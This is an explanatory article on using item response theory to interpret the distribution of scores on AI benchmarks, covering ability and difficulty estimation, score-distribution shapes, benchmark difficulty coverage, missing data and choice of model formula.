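# What the distribution of scores across an AI benchmark can reveal about capability

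## Background: from a table of passes and failures to an estimate of ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. In the simplest case, a model either passes or fails each item. Leaderboards usually report a single score for each model, the share of items it passed. The score doesn't show which items those were. Item response theory is a family of statistical methods that uses the full record of passes and failures to estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale.

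Item response theory comes from educational testing. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, published the first full version in 1952, Georg Rasch published a simpler one, developed independently in Denmark, in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum gave the formulas their present form in 1968 (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, *The History of Educational Measurement*). The theory entered AI evaluation in the mid-2010s. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) treated 128 machine-learning classifiers as the test-takers, and *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) brought the method to language processing.

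### The response matrix

Estimating ability starts with the response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. In this invented example, 1 means a pass and 0 means a failure.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
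| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| **Pass rate** | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% | |

A leaderboard would list B and C as tied, but their total scores don't show that C failed item 1, which even the weakest model passed, and passed item 5, which every other model failed. C may have an unusual mix of skills, item 5 may have a wrong answer key, or C may have been lucky.

Real matrices are far larger. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 items. To pass an item, a model generally has to refuse if the request is harmful, answer if the request only looks harmful, or make a true statement if the question tests truthfulness. "Ability" is therefore a technical term for any tendency that makes passes more likely, including a tendency to refuse. *Joint Estimation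 of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) limits the term further, to performance within one benchmark domain and one evaluation protocol, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

### The item characteristic curve and its formulas

Ability, usually written θ (theta), is a latent trait, meaning a quantity that analysts infer from the responses because they can't observe it directly. An item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale. Ignoring guessing and ceilings, a model whose ability equals b passes the item half the time.

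Items differ in discrimination as well as difficulty. Discrimination, a, measures how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe an item that only 10% of classifiers get right. Those 10% may be the best classifiers in the pool, or they may be scattered through it with no relation to overall accuracy. The pass rate is the same in both cases, but discrimination is high only in the first, where we can infer much about a classifier's ability from a pass.

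The item characteristic curve plots the probability of passing one item on the vertical axis against ability on the horizontal axis. It is usually a stretched S, low and flat on the left, where models are too weak for the item, then rising through the middle and flattening near the top on the right. A harder item has the same curve shifted to the right. Higher discrimination makes the rise steeper. With very low discrimination, the curve is close to a flat line, so weak and strong models pass about equally often.

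The simplest formula for the curve has one parameter per item:

P(pass) = σ(θ − b)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability of passing depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.7. This is the modern form of the Rasch formula. In Rasch's original 1960 version, as Clauser and colleagues describe it, proficiency and difficulty are both positive numbers, and the chance of success is proficiency divided by the sum of the two. Someone with proficiency 3 has a three in four chance of success on an item of difficulty 1. Taking logarithms of proficiency and difficulty gives the modern form.

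The two-parameter formula lets items differ in discrimination:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Each additional unit of ability now multiplies the odds of passing by e^a. The curve is steepest at θ = b, where its slope is a/4.

Both formulas send the pass probability of a very weak model toward zero, which is wrong for multiple choice. The three-parameter formula adds a lower limit, c:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

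*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes c as the chance that a minimally capable model answers correctly. With four options, c should be about 0.25, though it can be lower if one wrong option is especially tempting. The parameter makes no sense for some benchmarks. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, left it out for video games, where an agent that presses buttons at random should score poorly.

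The four-parameter formula also lowers the ceiling, from 1 to an upper limit d:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

*An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) tested this upper limit on four sets of student data. Adding it raised the likelihood in only two of them and generally left the students' ability estimates unchanged. The limit was originally introduced because able students sometimes slip. It is also useful for AI benchmarks because greater ability won't make a model agree with a wrong answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the limit to detect mislabelled items.

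The next table gives pass probabilities under the four formulas. Discrimination is 2 wherever the formula allows it to vary, the lower limit is 0.25, and the upper limit is 0.95.

| Ability minus difficulty | One parameter | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 26% | 26% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 34% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 60% |
| +1 | 73% | 88% | 91% | 87% |
| +2 | 88% | 98% | 99% | 94% |

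In the middle row, the last two columns are above 50% because, with guessing or a ceiling, difficulty marks the point halfway between the lower and upper limits. The right formula for a response matrix depends mostly on how many models it includes.

### From the formulas to an estimate

Suppose five items have known difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For any value of θ, the formula gives the probability of each pass and failure in a model's row, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole row. The ability estimate is the θ that makes this product largest. Under the one-parameter formula, a model with three passes gets an estimate of 0.59, and a model with four passes gets 1.93.

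Under the Rasch formula, the ability estimate depends only on how many items a model passes, not on which ones, so B and C in the first table would still be tied. The two-parameter formula can separate them because its estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items passed. If the five items in that table have discriminations of 2, 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, B's passes add up to 4.5 and C's to 2.5. Model D, with only two passes, reaches 3 and overtakes C. Lalor and colleagues found the same effect in real data, where some crowd workers had more correct answers but lower estimated ability than others who took the same test.

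Under these two formulas, a pass on a hard item earns no extra credit as long as every model answered the same items. The comparison depends on the discriminations of the items each model passed, not on their difficulties. With a guessing parameter, a pass on a hard item can even count for less than a pass on an easier one, because luck explains it nearly as well as ability would. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) gives an example of three test-takers who each get three of five items right. The one with the highest estimated score failed the hardest item, and one who passed that item came second.

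The analyst has to estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from the same matrix. One classic procedure, due to Birnbaum, starts with the models' raw scores as a rough guess at ability. It estimates the item parameters from those scores, re-estimates the abilities from the item parameters, and repeats these two steps until the estimates converge.

The resulting scale has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. Analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.2 is then 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the group used to fit the items. If that group consists of AI models, the average depends on which models were chosen. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that the estimates may change when the set of systems or problems changes.

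### Three assumptions

The estimates depend on three strong assumptions, which Sijtsma and Junker (2006) set out formally in *Item Response Theory*. Real data usually violate them a little.

The first is that one trait accounts for the responses. Safety benchmarks are a counterexample. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of their eight benchmarks. They found that models with high ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.77 and −0.67). A single "safety" score for all eight benchmarks would therefore mix two opposed tendencies. Some item response models allow for several traits. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) instead adds to the Rasch formula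 a term for how well a particular model suits a particular item.

The second assumption, monotonicity, is that the chance of passing never falls as ability rises. A wrong answer key violates it, because better models give the right answer more reliably and are marked as failing. The chance of passing can also dip at middling ability. Sijtsma and Junker describe a hypothetical multiple-choice item on which weak test-takers use a crude method that sometimes hits the right option by accident, while middling ones use a more elaborate, half-correct method that leads to a wrong option more often. In a real study, Lalor and colleagues asked roughly a thousand crowd workers whether "A man is performing on stilts" follows from a description of a man on stilts in a colourful costume. The chance of passing did not rise steadily with ability, and they dropped the item.

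The third assumption is local independence, which means that among models of equal ability, those that pass one item are no more or less likely to pass another. Items about the same short story are the standard exception. Suppose models of a given ability pass each of two such items half the time. A quarter of those models would pass both if the items were independent, but close to half would if both answers depended on the same sentence in the story. An analyst who ignores this link counts one piece of evidence twice and is too confident in the ability estimate. Human test-takers can also violate the assumption by learning during the test, but this is less of a concern for a language model that sees each item in a new conversation.

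Lalor and colleagues also list the condition that test-takers respond independently of each other. For students, this mostly means no copying. AI models often share training data or descend from the same base model, and Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that the patterns of passes and failures of any two had a correlation below 0.8.

Relaxing all of these restrictions would make the fit perfect, but Sijtsma and Junker point out that an item response model without restrictions can reproduce any data, and so explains nothing about them.

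### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

"The distribution of scores" can refer to several things. One is the distribution of scores across models, with one number per row of the response matrix (80, 60, 60, 40 and 20% in the example above). Another is the distribution of pass rates across items, with one number per column (80, 80, 40, 40 and 20%). The two always have the same average (52% here) because both average the same cells, but their shapes can differ completely. If half the items in a benchmark are trivial and the other half are impossible, every model scores 50% while the pass rates form two clumps, at 100% and 0%, so two clumps of items are not evidence of two kinds of model.

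The third distribution is of estimated abilities. Each model has one estimated ability, just as it has one score, but the two are on different scales. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them as "ability space" and "accuracy space". The conversion between them is not linear. In the earlier example with difficulties from −2 to 2, going from two passes to three raises the Rasch estimate by 1.18, and going from three to four raises it by 1.34. A fifth pass makes the estimate infinite, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better. Analysts often avoid this by assuming in advance that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates toward the middle. A histogram of estimated abilities then reflects that assumption as well as the data.

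A model can also have a high score but an unremarkable estimated ability. Lalor and colleagues tested an early neural network on pairs of sentences and placed it on a scale fitted to their crowd workers. On the easier of their two sets of items, it was 96.5% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from the other. Its estimated ability was only −0.13, slightly below the average worker's, because people found those items easy too. It was less accurate at spotting contradictions, at 87.9%, but its estimated ability there was 1.54, higher than that of about 94% of the workers.

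## Look at the raw scores first: how item difficulty shapes the distribution

Before fitting anything, an analyst can plot the models' scores and look at the shape. The plot may show one hump, a cluster of models near the top, or two groups with nothing between them. Part of that shape always comes from the items, so it doesn't reflect the models alone.

A model's expected score is the average of its chances of passing the n items, each read from the item's characteristic curve:

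S(θ) = [P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + Pₙ(θ)] / n

*Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015), a paper on physics tests, calls this the true score. The observed score also includes luck.

Every item's curve rises with ability, so S rises too, whatever the item difficulties. As long as one ability explains the models' answers, the scores rank the models correctly, apart from luck. But the gaps between scores don't reliably show the gaps in ability, because they also depend on how steep S is, and S is steepest at abilities that match the difficulty of many items.

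### Three models on six benchmarks

Three hypothetical models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 answer different sets of items. Discrimination is 1 except in the third row.

| Items in the benchmark | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at difficulty 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Half at −3, half at +3 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| All at 0, discrimination 4 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| All at −2 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
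| All at +2 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| All at 0, four answer options | 45% | 62.5% | 80% |

The models are the same in every row. In the second row they look nearly tied, because all three pass most of the easy half (88, 95 and 98%) and fail most of the hard half (2, 5 and 12%). In the third row they look like a failure, an average model and a near-perfect one. Nine models with abilities at equal steps from −2 to 2 would score 0, 0, 2, 12, 50, 88, 98, 100 and 100% on the third-row benchmark, so evenly spaced abilities can produce scores clustered at both ends. The weakest model seems far behind the other two on the easy benchmark in the fourth row, and the strongest seems far ahead on the hard benchmark in the fifth.

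Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, worked out how scores are distributed across a whole population. He assumed that abilities follow a bell curve, that half the population passes each item, and that the test is long enough for luck to average out. The shape of the score distribution then depends only on how closely each item correlates with ability. The middle column below gives the approximate discrimination in the logistic formula that corresponds to each correlation.

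| Correlation of each item with ability | Discrimination | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35 | Narrow bell curve |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | Wide hump over the full range |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | Low hump, nearly flat |
| 0.707 | 1.7 | Flat |
| 0.80 | 2.3 | U, with most scores near 0 or 100% |

The distribution is flat at that discrimination because the chance of passing an item equals the share of the population with lower ability, so someone at the 90th percentile scores 90%. Lord also showed that if the items discriminate well enough, a test-maker can produce any shape of distribution by choosing their difficulties. He thought such items were rare in tests for people.

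He checked the theory on 136 students who had answered 28 mathematics items, which he grouped into short tests. On the hard items, scores bunched at the bottom with a tail toward the top (skewness 1.0). On the easy items, they bunched at the top with a tail toward the bottom (skewness −1.0). Eight items of medium difficulty gave a flat, wide distribution with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, while a mix of five easy and five hard items gave a narrower hump with a standard deviation of 18 points. Someone who saw only the first two plots might have thought they showed a weak class and a strong one, rather than the same students.

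### The same effect in AI benchmarks

*ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch, and scores each attempt by the share of tests the new program passes. The average score was about 38% when the original program was in Go or Rust and 28% when it was in C or C++. The models ranked in largely the same order, but even the strongest models had median scores 15 to 20 points lower for C/C++ than for Go.

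Changing the weights of the items has a similar effect. In *AcuityBench* (2026), models judge how urgently a patient needs care. Giving the four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy and moved some models by up to three places. Leaving out one source of cases changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points and ranks by up to five places, but the top and bottom models kept their places. If a single ability determined the scores, only luck could reorder the models, so the rank changes in the middle are either noise or a hint of a second trait.

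The pass rate on each question shows how much of a benchmark separates models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, counted how many of twelve models passed each of 3,076 medical questions. All twelve passed 47.1% of the questions and failed another 3.5%, so only about half separated any of the models. Two versions of Google's MedGemma scored 84.7% and 78.1% overall. On the questions that separated models, their scores work out to 76% and 63%, so the gap doubles from under 7 points to 13.

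*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six models passed 45% of the questions, and all six failed 8%. The mix of questions matters here too, since all six passed 59% of the theory questions but only 25% of the case questions. *The Shared Word* (2026), a set of Dutch word puzzles, is at the other extreme. Across 27 combinations of model and settings, only four puzzles were solved by every combination and only four by none.

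These counts are not quite comparable, because all the models are more likely to pass an item when there are few of them. If each model independently has a 90% chance of passing an item, all of them will pass it 53% of the time with six models, 28% with 12 and 6% with 27. The bar at 100% in a histogram of pass rates may therefore shrink when the analyst adds models, even if the new ones are no weaker.

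### Chance and guessing

Observed scores also vary by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question across runs, from data noise, the variation that comes from using one set of questions rather than another, equally good set.

Suppose each benchmark in the first table has 100 items. The middle model's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points in the first row but only about 2 in the second, because the outcome on most items there is nearly certain. The second benchmark still ranks the two top models less reliably, because the strongest model's lead over the middle one shrinks even more, from 23 points to 5. If each model were run once, the middle one would have about an 8% chance of matching or beating the strongest on the second benchmark and almost no chance on the first.

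If someone drew new items for the second benchmark, data noise would be large, because a few extra easy items would raise every score. But they would raise all three scores almost equally, which is why Wang recommends comparing two models question by question. HumanEval is a coding benchmark with 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang calculates that two overall scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. If several models in a ranking fall within those margins, their order may not be meaningful.

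Guessing raises the bottom of the scale, and with four answer options it shrinks every distance between models by a quarter, as the last row of the first table shows. Answer options can also raise scores by much more than guessing would. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options and had another model grade the free-text answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Removing a 25% guessing floor would lower 82.3% only to about 76%, so most of the fall must have other causes, such as stricter grading or models picking out correct answers they could not have produced unaided. Scores fell most for the two medically specialised models, so the change of format did more than rescale the scores.

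### How benchmarks cover the range of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks in seven areas, including mathematics, coding and medicine. For 21 of them, they ran 12 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and gave each model 4 to 32 tries per item. The other four benchmarks test agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and for these they used existing results from 15 to 66 models, with one try per item. They fitted the one-parameter formula, adding a guessing parameter for multiple choice, and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest.

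Their first measure is how far the item difficulties are from an even spread. For example, five items might have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, while five evenly spread items would have difficulties of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Matching the two lists in order gives distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.22. This is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance items would have to move to turn one distribution into another.

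A theorem uses this distance to limit how much a benchmark can distort one model's lead over another. If the lead changes with difficulty at a rate of at most L, then the lead on the benchmark differs from the lead under the intended mixture of difficulties by at most L times the distance between the two mixtures. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is 0.164 from an even spread. If L is 0.5, meaning that the lead changes no faster than 50 points over the full range of difficulty, the lead on MATH-500 differs from the lead under an even spread by at most about 8 points, so a larger lead cannot reverse.

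Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from an even spread. The furthest was ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at 0.178.

The second measure is the largest gap, meaning the widest range of difficulty with no items in it. It was at least 0.10 in eight benchmarks. The table shows six of the 25 benchmarks, including AMC and AIME, two maths contests for American students. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the average largest gap when the same number of difficulties is drawn uniformly at random.

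| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even spread | Largest gap | Largest gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.11 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.14 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.14 |

The two measures pick out different benchmarks. MATH-500 has too many items in one region but no wide hole, while the AIME sets are fairly even overall but full of holes. The AIME holes are about what chance would produce with 30 items. HumanEval has a hole almost five times as wide as chance would produce, which suggests a real lack of problems at that difficulty. Sun and colleagues reply that a hole counts whatever its cause, which is fair if the concern is what a benchmark can detect.

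A second theorem applies when a model improves only on items within some band of difficulty. If the band is wider than the largest gap between item difficulties, it must contain at least one item, and enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement. Otherwise, the band may contain no items, in which case no number of runs will reveal it.

The theorem covers the worst case, in which an improvement doesn't follow the one-parameter formula behind the difficulty estimates. Under that formula, a rise in ability raises the chance of passing every item, so an improvement can't be hidden in a narrow band.

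Sun and colleagues tried to produce such improvements by training three models to improve near a gap in AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26. They then added one new item inside each gap. On the original 30 items, the average gain was between 0.1 and 1.0 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. With the new item included, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all significant. Those averages imply that the pass rate on the new item rose by about 72, 84 and 100 points. So a benchmark can miss a large change in what a model can do. But such a large gain on one problem, with little change on the other 30, could also come from training that happened to suit that problem. Several new items of the same difficulty but different content would help distinguish these explanations.

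### Why an even spread is only a default

Sun and colleagues defend the even spread with a third theorem. If nothing is known about where on the difficulty scale two models differ, an even spread is the only weighting that guarantees the measured lead will be no smaller than the average lead over the whole scale. They present the even spread as a neutral default and accept that a benchmark can be uneven if that suits its purpose. For example, a hospital that mostly gets routine questions doesn't need as many obscure ones.

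The default is also not fully neutral, because whether a spread is even depends on the scale. In the five-item example, the item at 1 is far from the rest. If we delete it and rescale, the other four are at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the distance from an even spread drops from 0.22 to 0.08. One extreme item can therefore make an otherwise balanced benchmark look lopsided. The difficulty of an extreme item is also hard to estimate, since nearly every model passes it or nearly every model fails it.

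An even spread of difficulties also doesn't give the most precise measurement. Lord compared 100-item tests with moderate discrimination and no guessing. The test on which every item had 50% difficulty discriminated better than the tests with a range of difficulties, for everyone within two and a half standard deviations of the average. Equal difficulty suits a class of students better than a group of AI models ranging from tiny to frontier systems. When the items discriminate sharply and the models differ widely, it leads to the pile-ups in the third row of the first table. A benchmark meant to last also needs items too hard for today's models.

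Some evidence favours evenness. Sun and colleagues reduced eight mathematics benchmarks to more evenly spread subsets and compared each subset's ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, whereas with random subsets of the same size it was about 0.90. However, one benchmark, Minerva-Math, accounted for three-fifths of the improvement, and three of the eight did not improve at all.

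The ordinary score gives every item equal weight, so the benchmark's designers determine how much each kind of item counts by choosing how many to include. *RankLLM* (2026) instead estimates difficulty and competence together and divides each item's difficulty among the models that pass it, so a pass counts for more on an item that few models solve.

### Humps, pile-ups and gaps

A single hump is weak evidence about the models' abilities, because models of identical ability would also produce one through prediction noise alone. If the hump is clearly wider than repeated runs of the same model would produce, the models do differ, but their abilities may not form a bell curve. For example, if two distinct groups of models were half a unit of ability apart and took a benchmark of 50 items at a difficulty midway between them, the groups would average 44% and 56%, each with a standard deviation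 of 7 points. The combined histogram would still show one hump.

A pile-up of scores at the top suggests that most of the items are too easy for these models. On a refusal benchmark, that may mean the requests are so plainly harmful that nearly every model refuses them. It doesn't show that the models are equal, and ability estimates near 100% are very uncertain. A pile-up in the middle can come from a gap in item difficulty. If half the items are at −1 and half at +1, with discrimination 4, the nine evenly spaced models from before score 1, 6, 25, 44, 50, 56, 75, 94 and 99%. Three models bunch around 50% because no items are at their level.

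Pile-ups also appear within one model's results. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests maintenance advice with questions built from 118 rules, about 45 questions per rule. The best of its 30 models were almost always right on many rules, and the worst were almost always wrong on many. The paper describes this as inconsistent with "a single competence level". That is correct if it means the same chance of answering correctly on every rule, since a model with a 50% chance on each question would almost never get 90% on 45 of them. But a single ability would produce the same pattern if some rules are easier than others. The evidence that the rules form two clusters is also weak. On the paper's index, values above 0.555 suggest two peaks, and the models averaged 0.439.

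A gap in the scores is the easiest shape to misread, because gaps tend to occur where there are many items. Many items of similar difficulty make S steep, so two models on either side of that difficulty get very different scores. In the nine-model example, the widest gaps are around 25% and 75%, where the models' abilities match the difficulty of the two clusters of items. Before treating a gap as a jump in capability, the analyst can score the same models again on a subset of items with a different spread of difficulty. A gap that closes or moves came from the items, while one that stays may also appear in the estimated abilities.

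## Fit an item response model and check that its estimates are stable

The analyst has to fit an item response model to the response matrix to find out whether a gap in the scores is also a gap in ability. This first requires deciding what a row stands for, what to do with empty cells, and which items to keep. The software will return an ability for every model and a difficulty for every item even if the data are too thin to support them, so the analyst also has to check how far the estimates move when the data change.

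### What a row stands for

For a set of exam questions, each row is usually one language model. For tasks that take many steps, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, makes each row a model plus its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and handles its errors. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, has 134 of these combinations. The ability estimated for each row is that of the combination, so a weaker model in a good scaffold can outrank a stronger one. To compare the models themselves, the analyst needs rows that share a scaffold.

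Scores also depend on the prompt. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has one version in which models complete code and another in which they follow written instructions, and the same model scores differently on the two. Using results from one version for some models and from the other version for the rest, in the same columns, would mix differences in ability with differences in the prompt.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept these settings constant for their 192 chat models. They collected one response from each model to each item, at temperature zero (the setting that makes a model's output least random), with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Each benchmark's own judge scored the responses. The resulting ability estimates describe the models under those settings, and the token limit could lower the estimate for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

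Each row should also represent a distinct system. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these had 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of model family and size.

Running the same model again isn't equivalent to adding another model. Suppose 12 models each answer an item 32 times, and each model either always passes it or always fails it. The 384 responses are then just 12 outcomes, each repeated 32 times. A fit that treats all 384 as independent will understate the standard error of the item's difficulty (the typical size of the estimation error) by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* avoids this by treating all of a model's responses, across all items, as one unit when it calculates standard errors for items.

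Repeats are still useful when a model's results vary. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, the median model changed its result on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests. The median was 25% on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. It was higher there because TruthfulQA's judge scores an answer by its similarity to reference answers, and small changes in wording can move the score across the threshold.

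### Missing results

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, keeps growing. Its matrix of 72 models and 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full because the older models ran on earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. Counting the empty cells as failures would badly understate the older models' scores. A model that solved 60% of 713 problems would drop to 41%. Averaging only over the problems each model tried is better, but it favours models that happened to get easier ones.

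An item response fit skips the empty cells. It estimates each model's ability from the items that model answered, using difficulties estimated from all the models that answered them. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two systems. One has an ability of 2 and faces only items of difficulty 1, while the other has an ability of −0.5 and faces only items of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its items, so with a discrimination of 1 both score 73%, despite a 2.5-unit gap in ability.

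Kang then simulated larger cases with known abilities and compared the true ranking with the rankings from simple averages and from a two-parameter fit. With no missing data, both matched the true ranking exactly. In a simulated test of eight cybersecurity products, a third of the results were missing, and some products faced mainly easy or mainly hard attacks. The rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.81 for the averages and 1.00 for the two-parameter fit. Kang also varied the share of missing data and the range of difficulty over 150 combinations. When the gaps depended on difficulty, the correlation for the averages fell as low as 0.24, with 70% of the data missing and difficulties spread over five units. When the gaps were random, it never fell below 0.77. The correlation for the two-parameter fit was at least 0.993 throughout.

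These results are close to a best case for the fit, because the data were simulated with the same two-parameter formula. Kang acknowledges this and presents the study as a test of averaging, not as evidence that real benchmarks follow the formula. Each simulated system also had at least 100 tries at each item it faced, so chance had little effect. The results show that the fit can correct for uneven difficulty when its assumptions hold.

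The fit would still fail if whether data are missing depends on the outcome. For example, if a developer publishes results only for the tasks its model passed, the fit can't account for the failures. It would also fail without overlap between the items that different models answered. If one group of models answered only set A and another group only set B, we can't tell from the responses which set is harder. Kang required at least two items per system and three systems per item. LiveCodeBench has much more overlap than that, because the newer models also ran on the old problems.

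Dropping every model with a missing score is simple, but it also discards that model's valid scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models, of which 169 had responses on all eight benchmarks. Only 134 of those 169 had a valid score on every item the researchers kept. The other 35 were missing at least one score because a judge failed. The researchers used the set of 134 only where their analysis needed a complete table.

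### Fractional responses

Some cells hold fractions because a model may pass an item on 7 of 10 tries, earn partial credit, or assign a probability of 0.7 to the right multiple-choice option. Rounding these fractions to a pass or a failure discards information. With partial credit, the cut-off also affects how hard a coding item appears, because more programs pass at least half of the tests than pass all of them.

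A small change to the fit lets it use the fractions. For a pass, an item contributes log P to the log-likelihood, where P is the probability of passing under the formula. For a failure, it contributes log(1 − P). For a fraction y, it contributes a mixture of the two:

y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)

This expression is largest when P = y, so a response of 0.7 pulls the fitted curve toward 0.7. *Joint Estimation* uses it to combine models that report probabilities with models that have only pass–fail responses. In its simulations, adding 50 models with probability responses to 100 pass–fail models improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 more pass–fail models. Adding pass–fail models to a group with probability responses at first made the item estimates worse, because the fit gave the noisier data equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the probabilities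 are, and the paper chose that noise level rather than measuring it.

The two kinds of response may also measure different things. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question has an average fractional response of 0.6, but it passes every question if its most likely option is taken as its answer. The paper found this effect on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. It compared 22 models whose responses were recorded as probabilities on one leaderboard and as passes and failures on another. Ability estimates tended to be higher when they were based on passes and failures. Converting the probabilities to passes and failures removed most of the difference in average scores, but differences for particular models and subjects remained. An analyst who mixes formats should therefore check some models in both.

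### Items with no variation

An item's estimated difficulty goes to minus infinity if every model passes it and to plus infinity if every model fails it, just as a model's estimated ability becomes infinite if it passes every item. Analysts usually remove these items before fitting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items with no variation or no answers, which reduced their set from 5,255 items to 5,067.

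The loss is much larger with few models. On about half of Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical questions, either all 12 models passed or all 12 failed. Removing such items doesn't change the order of the models' scores, but the analyst should record how many items were removed, because a later model may be the first to pass or fail one of them.

### Choosing the formula

Each extra parameter lets the curves follow the data more closely, including its noise. Two common criteria penalise extra parameters, and lower values are better on both. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 times the log-likelihood, plus a penalty of 2 for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the penalty of 2 with the natural logarithm of the number of respondents, which is about 5.1 for 170 models.

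Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the four formulas on each of their benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are new here. AdvBench and AHB, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, reward refusals as HarmBench does, and Health-ORSC covers health requests whose harm depends on context. The table shows how each of the other formulas differs from the two-parameter formula, with a negative number meaning the other formula did better.

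| Benchmark | One parameter, AIC | One parameter, BIC | Three parameters, AIC | Four parameters, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | +1005 | −632 | +1132 | +2834 |
| HarmBench | +615 | −304 | −60 | +895 |
| SORRY-Bench | +1088 | −280 | +450 | +1090 |
| Do-Not-Answer | +903 | −1560 | +1066 | +3284 |
| AHB | +578 | −1539 | +603 | +2049 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | +787 | −3319 | +2880 | +5756 |
| Health-ORSC | +748 | +125 | +183 | +400 |
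| TruthfulQA | +460 | −2089 | +1554 | +2997 |

The results clearly favour the two-parameter formula over the three- and four-parameter ones. Neither beat it by BIC on any benchmark, and adding a lower limit improved the AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passes some responses whatever the model does. On several benchmarks the optimisation failed, giving the four-parameter fit a lower likelihood than the three-parameter fit. The four-parameter formula includes the three-parameter one as a special case, so its best fit can't have a lower likelihood.

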